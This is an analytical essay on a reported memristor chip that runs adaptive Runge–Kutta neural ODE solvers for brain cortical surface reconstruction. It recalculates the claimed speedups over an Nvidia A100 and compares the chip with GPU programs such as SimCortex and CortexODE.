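Maier writes that the drift array updates the step length at the same time as the network produces the four samples. This description must be incomplete, because three of the samples depend on the step length. For instance, k₂ = f(x + h × k₁/2), so the chip needs a value of h before it can start computing k₂. If h turns out to be too long, k₁ is still valid but k₂, k₃ and k₄ are not, and the network must run again. Drift makes it easier to produce the next candidate for h, but on this account it doesn't save the network runs that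 a rejected step has already used.

Maier's statement that the search takes place "without any digital comparison" presents a similar difficulty. A memory cell has no access to the solver's error. Its conductance falls at the same rate whether the step is far too long or already short enough, so some other circuit must compare the error with the tolerance and stop the search. Maier's description of the loop includes such a test. Zheng and Valov say that the design removes the extra search for a suitable step, while 刁 says that the physics of the device carries it out. Most plausibly, the device generates the candidate steps and the surrounding circuits still select which one to accept.

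### How the chip could estimate the error

RK4 gives one answer per step and no estimate of how wrong it is. Maier's walk-through refers to "the error estimate" without explaining where it comes from, and neither 刁 nor Zheng and Valov explain this.

The chip could repeat each step as two half-steps, which would take 11 network runs per attempt instead of four. It could also use an embedded formula, which gets two estimates from mostly the same samples. *Personalized Algorithm Generation* (2021), a study of solvers designed by machine learning, cites work on such formulas from the 1960s onwards. Fehlberg's well-known version needs six samples, but Maier mentions only four.

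A cruder check, which needs no extra samples, is to compare k₂ and k₃, the two mid-step samples. A large difference suggests that the step is too long. In the RK4 example with a step of 0.5, they were −0.75 and −0.8125, about 8% apart. This check would be the easiest to build, but it doesn't directly measure the error in the new position.

The choice affects the timing, since 11 network runs take nearly three times as long as four. It also affects what the chip's tolerance of 10⁻⁷ means. The tolerance limits only the solver's error, not the network's, so it can be that tight even though the network uses four-bit weights.

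Random noise is harder to reconcile with the tolerance of 10⁻⁷, because it makes the same network give different velocities on successive runs. If a velocity of 1 varied by 1%, a step of 0.1 would move the vertex by 0.001 too much or too little, which is 10,000 times the tolerance. An error estimate based on comparing two runs would then mostly measure the noise. The designers may average over many reads, do part of the calculation digitally or use an estimate in which the noise largely cancels. Without that detail, it's uncertain how the hardware checks that the error is within the tolerance.

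Drift is useful in the drift array, but the cells in the weight array also drift, and there it is still a fault. Zheng and Valov list the build-up of drift errors over long operation as an open question.

### The chip as built

The team made the chip with a 40-nanometre process, which is much older than the A100's 7-nanometre process. The chip runs at 50 MHz, or 50 million clock cycles a second, while an A100 can reach about 1,400 MHz. Any advantage must therefore come from how much the chip does in each cycle and how much work it avoids.

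According to Peking University, each integration step passes through nine pipeline stages. A pipeline works like an assembly line, with every stage handling a different item at the same time. One cycle at 50 MHz lasts 20 nanoseconds, so if each stage takes one cycle, an item takes 180 nanoseconds to go through all nine. Once the pipeline is full, it can finish an item every 20 nanoseconds.

The chip needs 2.12 milliseconds, or 106,000 clock cycles, for one iteration. A single trip through the pipeline's nine stages takes far fewer cycles, so an iteration must cover many trips, presumably for many vertices. If one vertex entered the pipeline in each cycle, an iteration would have time for about 106,000 vertices, not far below the 120,000 to 160,000 in one of CortexODE's adult meshes. The similarity may be a coincidence, especially as each vertex needs at least four network runs per step.

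The network on the chip is probably smaller than CortexODE's, or else the designers split it into parts. The chip's largest matrix, 128 × 128, has 16,384 weights and takes up 32,768 cells, two for each weight. CortexODE's network has about 329,000 adjustable numbers, which would fill 20 such matrices. It also takes 375 brightness values per vertex, nearly three times as many inputs as the largest matrix accepts. Maier calls the chip's network "modest" but doesn't say how many matrices it uses. For a fair comparison, the A100 should have run the same network.

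Supporting circuits surround the arrays. Drivers put voltages on the rows and columns, a generator produces the SET and RESET pulses, other circuits check each written value, and the converter reads out the results. Computing in memory reduces data movement but requires translating between analogue and digital signals, so converters take up a good part of the area and power in many in-memory chips.

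Accounts differ on whether the chip's most quoted size, 0.28 square millimetres, includes these circuits. Peking University gives it as the area of the computing and drift arrays alone. The School of Integrated Circuits' announcement, as relayed by IT Home, does the same and lists the pulse generator and converters as additional equipment. Maier instead includes all the supporting circuits in that area, and Neuroscience News gives it as the size of the whole chip.

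The university's version is more credible because it comes from the designers' own institution and agrees with the school's post. A square with an area of 0.28 square millimetres is only about half a millimetre wide, but Guangming Daily describes a chip the size of a thumb, which suggests that the arrays occupy a small part of it. Using 0.28 square millimetres as the area of the complete system would therefore overstate the chip's speed per square millimetre.

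## Recalculating the speedup from the reported times

The paper's abstract gives speed ratios against the A100 but not the running times. Maier published some of those times on 1 September 2026, two months after the first headlines. In the benchmark, each system builds the white-matter and grey-matter meshes together from noisy MRI data.

| System | Error tolerance | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Memristor chip | 10⁻⁷ | 426 milliseconds |
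| Memristor chip | 10⁻¹ | 3.8 milliseconds |
| Neural dynamical system on a GPU | Varies | 1.8 to 21 seconds |
| FreeSurfer on 16 processor cores | Not applicable | About 12,000 seconds |

The GPU is presumably the A100. Maier doesn't match its two times to particular tolerances, but a tighter tolerance means more work, so the 21 seconds should belong to 10⁻⁷ and the 1.8 seconds to 10⁻¹. Dividing each GPU time by each chip time gives four ratios:

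| | Chip at 10⁻⁷ (0.426 s) | Chip at 10⁻¹ (0.0038 s) |
|---|---|---|
| GPU, slowest run (21 s) | 49 | 5,526 |
| GPU, fastest run (1.8 s) | 4.2 | 474 |

The published ratios are 50.38 and 478.18. Dividing the slower GPU time by the slower chip time gives 49, and dividing the faster GPU time by the faster chip time gives 474. Rounding can account for the small differences. A GPU time of 21.46 seconds would round to 21 and give 50.38, and a time of 1.817 seconds would round to 1.8 and give 478.18. The other two pairings give ratios far outside the published range.

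The 478-fold speedup therefore appears to come from the loosest tolerance, and the precise reconstruction in under half a second appears to correspond to the fiftyfold speedup. This is an inference from rounded, second-hand figures, and none of the other accounts confirms or contradicts it. The abstract gives the 10⁻⁷ tolerance only for the time of one iteration. Zheng and Valov say the range of speedups depends on tolerance and mesh resolution, but they don't say which settings produced the lowest or highest figure. Neither 刁 nor Peking University mentions a tolerance. Still, both ratios are unlikely to match the reported speedups by chance.

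The chip saves about 20.6 seconds per brain at the tight tolerance but only about 1.8 seconds at the loose one, even though the speedup ratio is larger at the loose tolerance.

FreeSurfer's 12,000 seconds (3 hours and 20 minutes) is about 570 times longer than even the slow GPU run. Changing the method therefore removes most of the waiting time without a new chip. The comparison favors the newer method, though, because FreeSurfer's full process includes many jobs besides moving the surfaces into place.

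### Why the ratio changes with the tolerance

Tightening the tolerance from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁷ makes the chip's run about 112 times as long but the GPU's only about 12 times as long, so the speedup falls from 478 to 50. Under the fifth-power rule for RK4, a tolerance a million times tighter should require at most about 16 times as many steps. The GPU's increase is roughly in line with that, but the chip's is far more than the rule can explain.

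The GPU program may have a large fixed cost, such as loading the scan and the network, that hides the growth in the solver's work. Suppose that the work really grows 112-fold on both machines. The GPU's two times then fit a fixed cost of 1.63 seconds plus 0.173 seconds for each unit of work:

1.63 + 1 × 0.173 ≈ 1.8 seconds

1.63 + 112 × 0.173 ≈ 21 seconds

The chip takes 0.0038 seconds per unit, so at any tolerance it would be about 46 times faster than the GPU at the solver's own work. On this reading, the 478 figure mostly reflects the GPU program's startup time.

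Alternatively, the chip may need more time for each step when the tolerance is tight. Drift slows over time, so a search that relies on a lot of drift could take much longer than one that ends after a pulse or two. Noise could also lengthen each step. If the chip averages repeated reads to suppress random errors, reducing the noise tenfold takes a hundred reads.

Mesh resolution might also differ between the runs. A GPU processes thousands of vertices at once, so a coarser mesh that leaves some of its units idle saves little time. The chip seems to process vertices one after another in a pipeline, so a mesh with a tenth of the vertices could take a tenth of the time. If the 3.8-millisecond run used a coarser mesh as well as a looser tolerance, that would explain much of the 112-fold difference.

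### The comparison with specialised chips

The abstract also gives a range of 3.82 to 36.27 times faster than specialised hardware (ASICs), which can be used to test these explanations. According to 刁, the new chip and the hardware it was compared with performed the same neural-dynamics operations. None of the published accounts names the ASICs.

One guess is the design in *eNODE* (Zhu, Tao and Zhang, 2023) for running and training this kind of network on small devices. Yaoyu Tao is also the second author of the *Science* paper, so the team knew the design. Another guess is the FPGA accelerator that Cai and colleagues built in 2023, although an FPGA isn't an ASIC.

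The numbers reveal more than the descriptions do. Dividing the A100 ratio by the specialised-hardware ratio at each end of the range gives nearly the same answer:

50.38 / 3.82 = 13.19

478.18 / 36.27 = 13.18

Two unrelated comparisons would rarely agree so closely. The likeliest explanation is that both ranges cover the same runs, and that the rival is about 13.2 times faster than the A100 at both ends. The fiftyfold and 478-fold figures then split into two factors:

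| | Tight tolerance | Loose tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised rival against the A100 (calculated) | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| New chip against the specialised rival | 3.82 | 36.27 |
| New chip against the A100 | 50.38 | 478.18 |

If this is right, most of the fiftyfold speedup comes from specialisation and could have been achieved without phase-change memristors. The memristor chip contributes a further factor of about four. The 13.2-fold speedup from specialisation is similar to the 18-fold speedup of Cai and colleagues' digital accelerator, although that design used a third-order Runge–Kutta method and different datasets.

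The constant factor also counts against a large fixed overhead on the GPU as the explanation for the 478 figure. The rival specialised chip would need the same proportion of fixed overhead to slow down by the same factor as the A100, which is unlikely in hardware built for low latency. The same objection applies to a coarser mesh if the rival also processes vertices one after another. More probably, something in how the new chip operates makes it unusually fast at loose tolerances or unusually slow at tight ones. This argument fails if the team estimated the rival's times by dividing the A100's times by a fixed number, because the factor would then be constant by construction.

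The reported times also seem to conflict with the claim, repeated by TrendForce, that the chip is the first of its kind to work in milliseconds. The new chip takes 2.12 milliseconds per iteration at a tolerance of 10⁻⁷. If the older design it was compared with is 3.82 times slower at that tolerance, that design needs about 8.1 milliseconds, which is below the 10-millisecond limit in the paper's title. Either an older design had already met the limit or the factor of 3.82 doesn't apply to a single iteration. Even the upper ratio gives 77 milliseconds, less than the "hundreds of milliseconds" per step that Maier attributes to earlier dedicated chips.

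The chip uses 11.75 to 24.73 times less power than specialised hardware. Neuroscience News lists the same figures in its key facts as a reduction in energy, which understates the energy saving because the chip also finishes sooner. The speed ratio depends much more on the choice of run than the power ratio does, since its upper figure is nearly ten times the lower one, compared with about twice for power.

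### Amdahl's law and the rest of the speedup

Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job on the time for the whole. It takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a part takes up a fraction p of the original time and becomes s times faster, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

1 − p is the fraction of the original running time that the improvement doesn't affect. However large s is, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p).

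*PointODE* (2025) describes an FPGA accelerator for a neural network with built-in differential equations that classifies three-dimensional shapes. It runs feature extraction 4.9 times faster than an ordinary processor, but the whole job only 3.7 times faster. Solving the formula for p shows that feature extraction took about 92% of the original time.

The gap is wider in *A Cost-Efficient FPGA Implementation of Tiny Transformer Model using Neural ODE* (2024), where the accelerated part runs 34.01 times faster and the whole job 9.85 times faster. By the same calculation, the accelerator didn't speed up about 7% of the original running time, and that part takes up nearly three-quarters of the new running time. Even if the other 93% took no time at all, the whole job would be only about 13 times faster.

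Zheng and Valov estimate that weight movement accounts for a quarter of the delay, so p = 0.25 and eliminating weight movement alone would give a speedup of at most 1.33. Even with no weight movement, the chip would have to do the rest of the work about 38 times faster to reach a speedup of 50.38, and about 359 times faster to reach 478.18.

The law also means that the chip can leave at most 1/50.38, or about 2%, of the A100's running time unimproved in the tight-tolerance run, and at most 1/478.18, or about 0.2%, in the loose one. A single improvement can't produce ratios like these unless it affects nearly everything the processor does.

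The obvious source for the rest of the speedup is a faster search for a step length. Suppose this search took up all of the three-quarters of the original time that wasn't spent moving weights. Eliminating the time spent moving weights and cutting the search time by 77%, the best result of Cai and colleagues' earlier method, would leave 0.75 × 0.23, or about 17%, of the original time, which is a speedup of 5.8. This estimate is generous, because the three-quarters also includes the network's own arithmetic.

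The arithmetic therefore has to become much faster too, which is the purpose of the weight array and the pipeline. The published summaries don't break down the A100's time into search, arithmetic and data transfers, so they don't show how much of the speedup comes from drift alone.

Amdahl's law matters for the finished brain model as well. The abstract describes its time as the end-to-end latency of the neural dynamical system, and Maier limits the speedup to the integration step and the particular pipeline that the team used. If the program first has to label the white matter and repair the starting mesh on another processor, that time stays the same. Suppose this preparation takes one second with either machine:

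| | Preparation plus A100 | Preparation plus chip | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight tolerance | 22 s | 1.426 s | 15 |
| Loose tolerance | 2.8 s | 1.0038 s | 2.8 |

The second is only an illustration, but it reverses the order of the two results. The 478-fold speedup falls to less than threefold overall, while the fiftyfold speedup falls to fifteenfold.

### What the team measured and what it simulated

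The 2.12 milliseconds for one iteration is probably the most direct measurement of the chip, because the team fabricated the hardware and the abstract mentions simulation only for the end-to-end comparison with the A100. But a complete reconstruction at a precision of 10⁻⁷ takes 426 milliseconds, as long as about 201 such iterations. That is about 43 times the 10-millisecond limit, although each iteration is well within it.

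The run at the loosest tolerance takes 3.8 milliseconds, which is less than the time for two iterations at 2.12 milliseconds each. Iterations may be shorter when the tolerance is loose, or the solver may need only one or two. Either way, only the run at the loosest tolerance is known to finish a complete reconstruction within 10 milliseconds.

The times for the complete runs are partly simulated, so they depend on whether the simulation includes the time for steps such as loading data onto the chip. Suppose the network takes 128 one-byte inputs for each vertex, the most that the chip's largest matrix accepts, and the mesh has 150,000 vertices. Running the network once for every vertex then requires 19.2 megabytes of input. A 32-bit connection at the chip's 50 MHz carries 0.2 gigabytes a second, so the transfer alone would take 96 milliseconds, about 45 times as long as the reported iteration.

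A wider connection or more storage on the chip would remove this delay, and the team may well have modelled either. A simulation that left out the transfer would still give a very low latency. The abstract doesn't give enough detail to show which delays the team counted.

Other work on memristor solvers relies even more on calculation. *Efficient lattice field theory simulation using adaptive normalizing flow* estimates energy by counting the multiplications in the model. It assigns 549 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) to each digital multiplication and the addition that follows it, and 2.0 femtojoules to each multiplication in the memory array, excluding the supporting circuits. The second figure is based on 0.2 volts across 50 µS for 10 nanoseconds, but those settings give 20 femtojoules, since energy is voltage squared times conductance times time. There may be a good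 explanation, such as an average voltage below 0.2, but measuring a working system would avoid relying on these assumptions.

The same work scales the analogue and digital hardware to equal chip area before comparing their speed. The *Science* abstract compares latencies without adjusting for area, so its comparison doesn't show how much computing either design does per square millimetre.

### Errors from mixing the two ends of the range

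The website Live in the Future multiplies the half-second run by 478, the wrong end of the range, to get an A100 time of 239 seconds, or about four minutes. Multiplying by 50 instead gives about 25 seconds, close to Maier's 21. The website then multiplies 239 seconds by the A100's maximum power of 400 watts to get 95,600 joules per reconstruction. With Maier's 21 seconds, the same calculation gives 8,400 joules.

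The website assumes, based on similar research chips, that the chip draws up to 0.2 watts, so the A100 would draw 2,000 times more power. The energy ratio is the power ratio multiplied by the speed ratio, which gives about 100,000 for the half-second run. The website's figure of a million could only apply to the 3.8-millisecond run. Both figures depend on the 0.2 watts, which appears in neither the abstract nor the university's account, and on the A100 running at full power throughout.

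The website also describes the 478-fold result as measured, although part of it was simulated. Its advice to wait for an independent comparison on identical datasets and hardware is sensible, and that comparison should also use the same tolerance and mesh.

刁 opens the article by saying that a complex mathematical task currently takes more than ten minutes and that the new work reduces this to milliseconds. Maier's longest GPU run takes 21 seconds and FreeSurfer takes over three hours, so neither matches the ten-minute figure. 刁 may be referring to some other task.

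The "5,089×" that Maier found in an editorial summary could also come from mixing runs. Dividing the slowest GPU time by the fastest chip time gives about 5,500, but rounding can't bring that below about 5,300. A missing decimal point would turn 50.89 into 5,089, but the figure in the abstract is 50.38. Neither explanation fits exactly, so Maier is right to set the figure aside.

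## Checking what the chip was compared with

A speedup depends on the slower machine as much as on the faster one. If the A100 had finished in half the time, the reported speedups would have ranged from 25 to 239 times instead of 50 to 478. The A100's time depends on both the GPU and the program it ran.

### The A100 and its successors

Nvidia introduced the A100 on 14 May 2020. The company claimed that the chip trained neural networks 20 times as fast as its three-year-old Volta line, according to *Nvidia introduces new graphics chips aimed at speeding A.I. apps* (Pressman, 2020). By late 2026 Nvidia was selling Rubin, a GPU three generations newer than the A100. Systems built around Rubin brought in $20 billion in their first quarter on sale, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

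The figures below come from Nvidia's A100 datasheet and Rubin product page. Tensor cores are units inside the GPU that multiply small matrices. TF32 is a number format they use, which keeps about three significant digits.

| Peak figure | A100 | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, trillion operations a second | 19.5 | 130 | 6.7 |
| TF32 on tensor cores, trillion operations a second | 156 | 2,000 | 12.8 |
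| 16-bit on tensor cores, trillion operations a second | 312 | 4,000 | 12.8 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 1.6 to 2.0 | 19.2 | 9.4 to 12.3 |

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* puts Rubin's peak rate for running trained models in a four-bit format at five times that of Blackwell, the previous generation. It also lists Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes a second, higher than the figure now on Nvidia's page.

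If a newer GPU runs the brain-surface job k times faster than the A100, the chip's advantage over it is the published ratio divided by k:

| k | Chip's speedup over the newer GPU |
|---|---|
| 1 (the A100) | 50 to 478 |
| 2 | 25 to 239 |
| 5 | 10 to 96 |
| 12.8 | 4 to 37 |

Taking k from the table of peak figures would be a mistake, because a peak rate assumes that every arithmetic unit is always busy. Newer GPUs gain speed mostly by doing more things at once, which doesn't speed up a chain of steps where each step needs the previous step's result.

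The A100's launch shows how misleading a peak figure can be. The factor of 20 that Pressman reported seems to come from dividing the A100's TF32 rate in a mode that skips some of the weights (312) by the ordinary 32-bit rate (15.7) of the V100, the Volta GPU it replaced. On nine scientific programs, the A100 was only 1.5 to 2.1 times faster than the V100, according to slides from ALCF (2021), an American supercomputing centre. The more modest peak figures didn't predict this result either, because several programs sped up by more than both the ordinary 32-bit rate (1.24-fold) and memory bandwidth (1.73-fold) had increased.

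The only way to find k is to run the same program on a newer GPU, and no published account of the chip reports such a test. k may differ between the two ends of the range, because the run at the loose tolerance probably involves less arithmetic and more waiting. A k of 5 is a reasonable guess for illustration, but 2 would not be surprising.

### Why small sequential steps can leave a GPU idle

A GPU program runs as a series of kernels, which are pieces of work that the computer's main processor sends to the GPU. Launching a kernel takes a few microseconds, say 5, regardless of its size.

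Multiplying one vertex's inputs by a 128 × 128 matrix takes 32,768 operations. An A100 needs 1.7 nanoseconds for this at its ordinary 32-bit peak, so the launch would take about 3,000 times as long as the arithmetic. If the program batches the work by sending 150,000 vertices in the same launch, the arithmetic takes 250 microseconds and the launch adds only 2%.

The A100 has 108 processing units, each with many arithmetic units. A coarse mesh, or a program that handles the vertices in small groups, leaves most of them idle. The program can't use the idle units to start the next step early, because that step begins from positions the current step is still computing. The same is true within an RK4 step, where k₂ depends on k₁.

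An adaptive step size adds another pause. After each attempted step, the program has to combine the errors of all the vertices into one number and compare it with the tolerance. In a simple implementation, the GPU sends the result to the main processor and waits for instructions. Software solvers also commonly use one step length for the whole mesh, so a few difficult vertices in a deep fold can force short steps on all the others.

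Programmers can recover much of this lost time. A fused kernel computes several layers of the network in one launch and keeps the intermediate results close to the arithmetic units. It could keep the weights there too, since three 128 × 128 matrices at 16 bits per weight take 98 kilobytes and ALCF lists 192 kilobytes of fast memory in each of the A100's processing units. For a network this small, the GPU doesn't need to fetch the weights from its main memory at every step, which weakens the argument that in-memory computing avoids a bottleneck here.

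Lower precision is another possible saving. The chip's weights have only about four bits, and the A100's peak rate for four-bit integers is 1,248 trillion operations a second, 64 times its ordinary 32-bit rate. Reducing the precision of the vertex positions is riskier. If coordinates run from −1 to 1, as in CortexODE, neighbouring 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. A tolerance of 10⁻⁷ is less than two of these gaps, so rounding alone could make a 32-bit solver reject good steps. The 21-second run may have included many such rejections, or it may have used slower 64-bit arithmetic to avoid them. Neither the abstract nor Maier's account gives the precision used.

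Processing several brain scans at once would help a research archive more than a surgeon. Ma and colleagues report that their whole CortexODE pipeline needs 5.29 gigabytes of GPU memory. The larger A100 has 80 gigabytes, and its owner can divide it into as many as seven parts with 10 gigabytes each. It could then process seven scans at once, which would raise throughput without reducing the latency of each scan.

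### A lower bound on the A100's time

Counting the arithmetic gives a rough idea of how fast a perfect program could be. The published descriptions leave out several of the necessary numbers, so the estimate rests on these assumptions:

- The network has three layers of 128 × 128 weights, or 49,152 in all. Maier gives the matrix sizes but not the number of layers.
- Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition per vertex.
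- There are four meshes of 150,000 vertices, or 600,000 vertices together.
- The solver takes 20 RK4 steps with four network runs each, rejects none of them and checks errors for free.
- The GPU works at its peak rate throughout, and launches, memory traffic and reading the scan take no time.

The total is then

49,152 × 2 × 600,000 × 80 ≈ 4.7 trillion operations

An A100 would need 0.24 seconds for this in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 0.03 seconds in TF32 and 0.015 seconds in 16-bit. No real program reaches these times. For instance, if every layer wrote its results to main memory as 32-bit numbers and the next layer read them back, the GPU would have to move about 147 gigabytes. At the smaller A100's bandwidth, that would take 95 milliseconds, three times as long as the TF32 arithmetic. Fused kernels remove this kind of delay.

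The A100 in the chip's benchmark took 1.8 to 21 seconds. Under the same assumptions, it could complete about 1,700 steps in 21 seconds at its 32-bit peak, and about 150 in 1.8 seconds. A tight tolerance might require hundreds of steps, so the GPU could have spent most of the 21 seconds on the network's arithmetic. A tolerance of 10⁻¹ should need only a few steps, which suggests that the GPU spent most of the 1.8 seconds on something else.

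CortexODE shows roughly how fast an ordinary program can run on a GPU. Its network needs about 658,000 operations per vertex each time it runs. Moradkhani and Bouix timed its surface-building stage at 0.784 seconds for all four meshes on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. If CortexODE took its usual 20 steps on meshes of about 140,000 vertices, it did 7.4 trillion operations, or 9.4 trillion a second. That is nearly half the A100's ordinary 32-bit peak. The steps run one after another, but each processes enough vertices to keep the GPU fairly busy.

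By comparison, the new chip's arithmetic rate looks low. According to Maier, an array completes a matrix multiplication in one clock cycle. A 128 × 128 array at 50 MHz therefore does

32,768 × 50,000,000 ≈ 1.6 trillion operations a second

This is about a sixth of the rate that CortexODE reached on the workstation GPU. The chip would need nearly 300 such arrays working at once to do arithmetic 50 times faster than that program. Otherwise, either the chip does far less arithmetic than the GPU for the same result, or the A100's program was much less efficient than CortexODE. Both are possible, and the chip's way of choosing steps is meant to reduce arithmetic by avoiding repeated work.

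The mesh size is also unclear. At 50 MHz, the 3.8-millisecond run lasts 190,000 cycles. If one vertex can enter the network in each cycle and every vertex needs four network runs, the chip can process 47,500 vertices for a single step, which is too few for four full-size adult meshes. Either the loose run used much coarser meshes, or the simulated system has many arrays working in parallel. A coarse mesh would favour the chip, because the A100 would be running small kernels with units idle.

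### GPU programs that approach 426 milliseconds

The A100 ran a neural dynamical system with the same kind of solver as the chip, but a hospital only needs the surfaces and can use any program that produces good ones. *V2C-Long*, a 2025 paper on tracking one person's cortex over time, notes that programs that deform a ready-made mesh are usually the fastest and run in seconds on recent GPUs. Some of these programs now take well under a second.

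Moradkhani and Bouix timed six programs on the same RTX A6000, using scans of two people from each of 14 collections. In *SimCortex*, Moradkhani, Rushmore and Bouix (2025) had earlier timed the first version of their program on a workstation with two GPUs of that model. In *Conditional Temporal Attention Networks for Neonatal Cortical Surface Reconstruction*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2023) ran CoTAN, their program for newborns' brains, on an RTX 3080, a gaming GPU. In the table, the error is the average distance from the reference surfaces, and the last column gives the share of self-intersecting triangles.

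| Program | Surfaces built | Time | Error | Self-intersecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTAN | Two, newborn | 0.21 s | 0.12 mm | 0.07% |
| SimCortex, first version | Four | 0.28 s | 0.32 mm | 0.04% |
| SimCortex v2 | Four | 0.594 s | 0.253 mm | 0.044% |
| Vox2Cortex | Four | 0.685 s | 0.482 mm | 1.116% |
| CortexODE | Four | 0.784 s | 1.124 mm | 0.217% |
| CorticalFlow++ | Four | 3.491 s | 0.358 mm | 0.343% |
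| CorticalFlow | Four | 5.386 s | 0.435 mm | 0.770% |
| V2C-Flow | Four | 6.792 s | 0.255 mm | 2.843% |

The first version of SimCortex is faster than the chip's 426-millisecond run and needs no special hardware. CoTAN would take about 420 milliseconds for both halves of the brain, almost the same as the chip. SimCortex v2 takes 1.4 times as long as the chip. The fiftyfold speedup at the tight tolerance almost disappears when the chip is compared with programs like these.

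The 3.8-millisecond run, however, is far faster than anything else in the table. Even the first version of SimCortex takes 74 times as long. That advantage is useful only if the chip's surfaces are good enough at such a loose tolerance.

These programs are fast largely because they avoid the work the chip was built to speed up. CortexODE normally takes 20 equal steps with Euler's method and never checks the error. CoTAN takes 50 equal steps for each surface, and its large network runs only once, to fill a three-dimensional grid with velocities. CoTAN then finds each vertex's velocity by interpolating between the nearest grid points, which takes much less computation than running a network for every vertex at every step.

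SimCortex also uses a grid, but it replaces most of the steps with a shortcut called scaling and squaring. *The Developing Human Connectome Project* (2024), which describes a program for newborns, gives the rule behind it:

φ_t = φ_(t/2) ∘ φ_(t/2)

Here φ_t is the map that takes every point to its position after time t, and the circle means applying one map after the other. If the velocities don't change with time, moving for one second is the same as moving for half a second twice. The program therefore computes one very short step for the whole grid, applies it to itself to get a step twice as long, and repeats. The first version of SimCortex doubles the step seven times, which covers 2⁷ = 128 short steps.

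For dx/dt = −x, a step of 1/128 multiplies every position by 127/128. Squaring that number seven times gives the result of 128 steps, 0.366, which is close to the exact answer of 0.368. The seven operations run in sequence, but each is a large, regular calculation that suits a GPU.

A more accurate solver needn't be much slower either. Santa Cruz, Lebrat and colleagues (2022) adopted one for *CorticalFlow++*, the successor to CorticalFlow, and report that the running time barely changed.

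### Where the times are not comparable

The 0.28 seconds for SimCortex is the least certain of the good results. In the same 2025 tests, CorticalFlow++ took 0.70 seconds, but Moradkhani and Bouix later measured 3.491 seconds on the same model of GPU, about five times as long. The two times for Vox2Cortex, however, agree well (0.77 and 0.685 seconds). The later tests included an explicit wait for the GPU to finish before the clock stopped. Without this wait, a timer can stop too early, because a GPU can return control to the program before it has finished the work. The later paper's 0.594 seconds for SimCortex v2 is safer to compare with the chip's time.

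CoTAN's result doesn't carry over directly to adults. Its designers trained and tested it only on the left half of newborns' brains. Newborns have narrower grooves than adults and their scans have less contrast, but the youngest also have much smoother brains. CoTAN uses about 140,000 vertices per mesh, as many as an adult mesh in CortexODE, so its speed doesn't come from a coarser surface.

The programs also differ in what they guarantee. Moradkhani and colleagues point out that Vox2Cortex does not guarantee correct topology. Flow-based programs guarantee that a surface won't intersect itself only if their steps are short enough. When CoTAN's designers cut its steps from 50 to 5, the share of self-intersecting triangles in the pial surface rose from about 0.07% to 2.99%. The time saved by using too few steps would therefore not be worth the added errors, and the same may be true of the chip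 at its loosest tolerance.

CortexODE's error of 1.124 millimetres looks far worse than the average of under 0.2 millimetres in its own paper. Moradkhani and Bouix ran each program with its published weights, without retraining it for the new scans. They acknowledge that this may have disadvantaged some rivals.

None of the times in the table include preparation. Moradkhani and Bouix also timed each program from the original scan to the finished surfaces, and the totals ran from 24 seconds for CortexODE to 174 seconds for SimCortex v2. SimCortex v2 builds surfaces fastest of the six but has the slowest total, because preparing the scan and the starting meshes takes so long. Ma and colleagues reported less than five seconds for the whole CortexODE pipeline on their own computer, so the total evidently depends a lot on the machine and on which steps are timed.

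These totals give a realistic version of the earlier Amdahl's law calculation. CortexODE spends about 23.4 of its 24.15 seconds on preparation. If a chip built the surfaces in 3.8 milliseconds instead of 0.784 seconds, the user would wait about 3% less. Faster preparation would save the user far more time.

Slower programs often do more than build surfaces. *FastSurfer* (Henschel, Conjeti and colleagues, 2020) describes a replacement for FreeSurfer that also labels 95 kinds of structure throughout the brain. Ma and colleagues put its total time at over half an hour. *Fast cortical surface reconstruction from MRI using deep learning* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2022) shows that FastCSR could rebuild the surfaces of three stroke patients for whom FreeSurfer had failed, an ability that a hospital might reasonably value more than saving a few seconds.

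### How earlier speedup claims went wrong

In the late 2000s, many papers made similar claims for GPUs, reporting that one ran some calculation 100 or even 1,000 times faster than an ordinary processor. In 2010 Victor Lee and colleagues at Intel re-examined these claims in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*. They took 14 calculations that suit parallel hardware and carefully tuned the code for both an Nvidia GPU and an Intel processor. On average, the GPU was only about 2.5 times faster.

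Intel sold the processors that the GPUs were supposed to beat, so it had an obvious interest in the result, but its criticism was sound. Many of the earlier comparisons had compared carefully tuned GPU code with ordinary code that used only part of the processor's capacity. The large ratios were real measurements, but they partly reflected differences in programming effort.

The same imbalance can easily arise with a new chip, even when everyone acts in good faith. Its designers spend years fitting the hardware to one calculation, then run the baseline with standard software that nobody has tuned for that job. The published accounts of the *Science* paper don't mention fused kernels or lower precision on the A100, or how many vertices it handled per launch, so there is no way to tell from them how much the baseline was tuned.

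The new ratio need not shrink by as much as the GPU claims did. A program that ran five times faster on the A100 would reduce the speedup to between 10 and 96, as would a GPU with a k of 5. If the better program ran on the newer GPU, the two factors might multiply, reducing the speedup to between about 2 and 19. The combined reduction might also be smaller, because a program that keeps an A100 busy may not keep a much larger GPU busy.

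### The case for the researchers' choice

Running the same algorithm on both machines is a sensible way to find out what the hardware contributes. If the chip had run its adaptive solver and the A100 had run SimCortex, the ratio would have mixed the effect of the memristors with that of a different method. It would also have been hard to tell whether the outputs were equally good.

The brain surface is a test case for neural dynamical systems in general, and the GPU shortcuts don't work for all of them. Scaling and squaring needs velocities that don't change over time, and a grid of velocities is practical in three dimensions but not in 50. Where no such shortcut works, the adaptive solver may be the best method available, in which case the comparison with the A100 is the relevant one.

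An older GPU is also a reasonable choice. Cai and colleagues used the A100 as the baseline for their digital accelerator in 2023, so keeping it makes the two designs easier to compare. The A100 already has the advantages of a much newer manufacturing process than the prototype's and a very large chip, which Nvidia lists at 826 square millimetres. Comparing a laboratory prototype with Rubin would widen that gap and show less about the circuit design.

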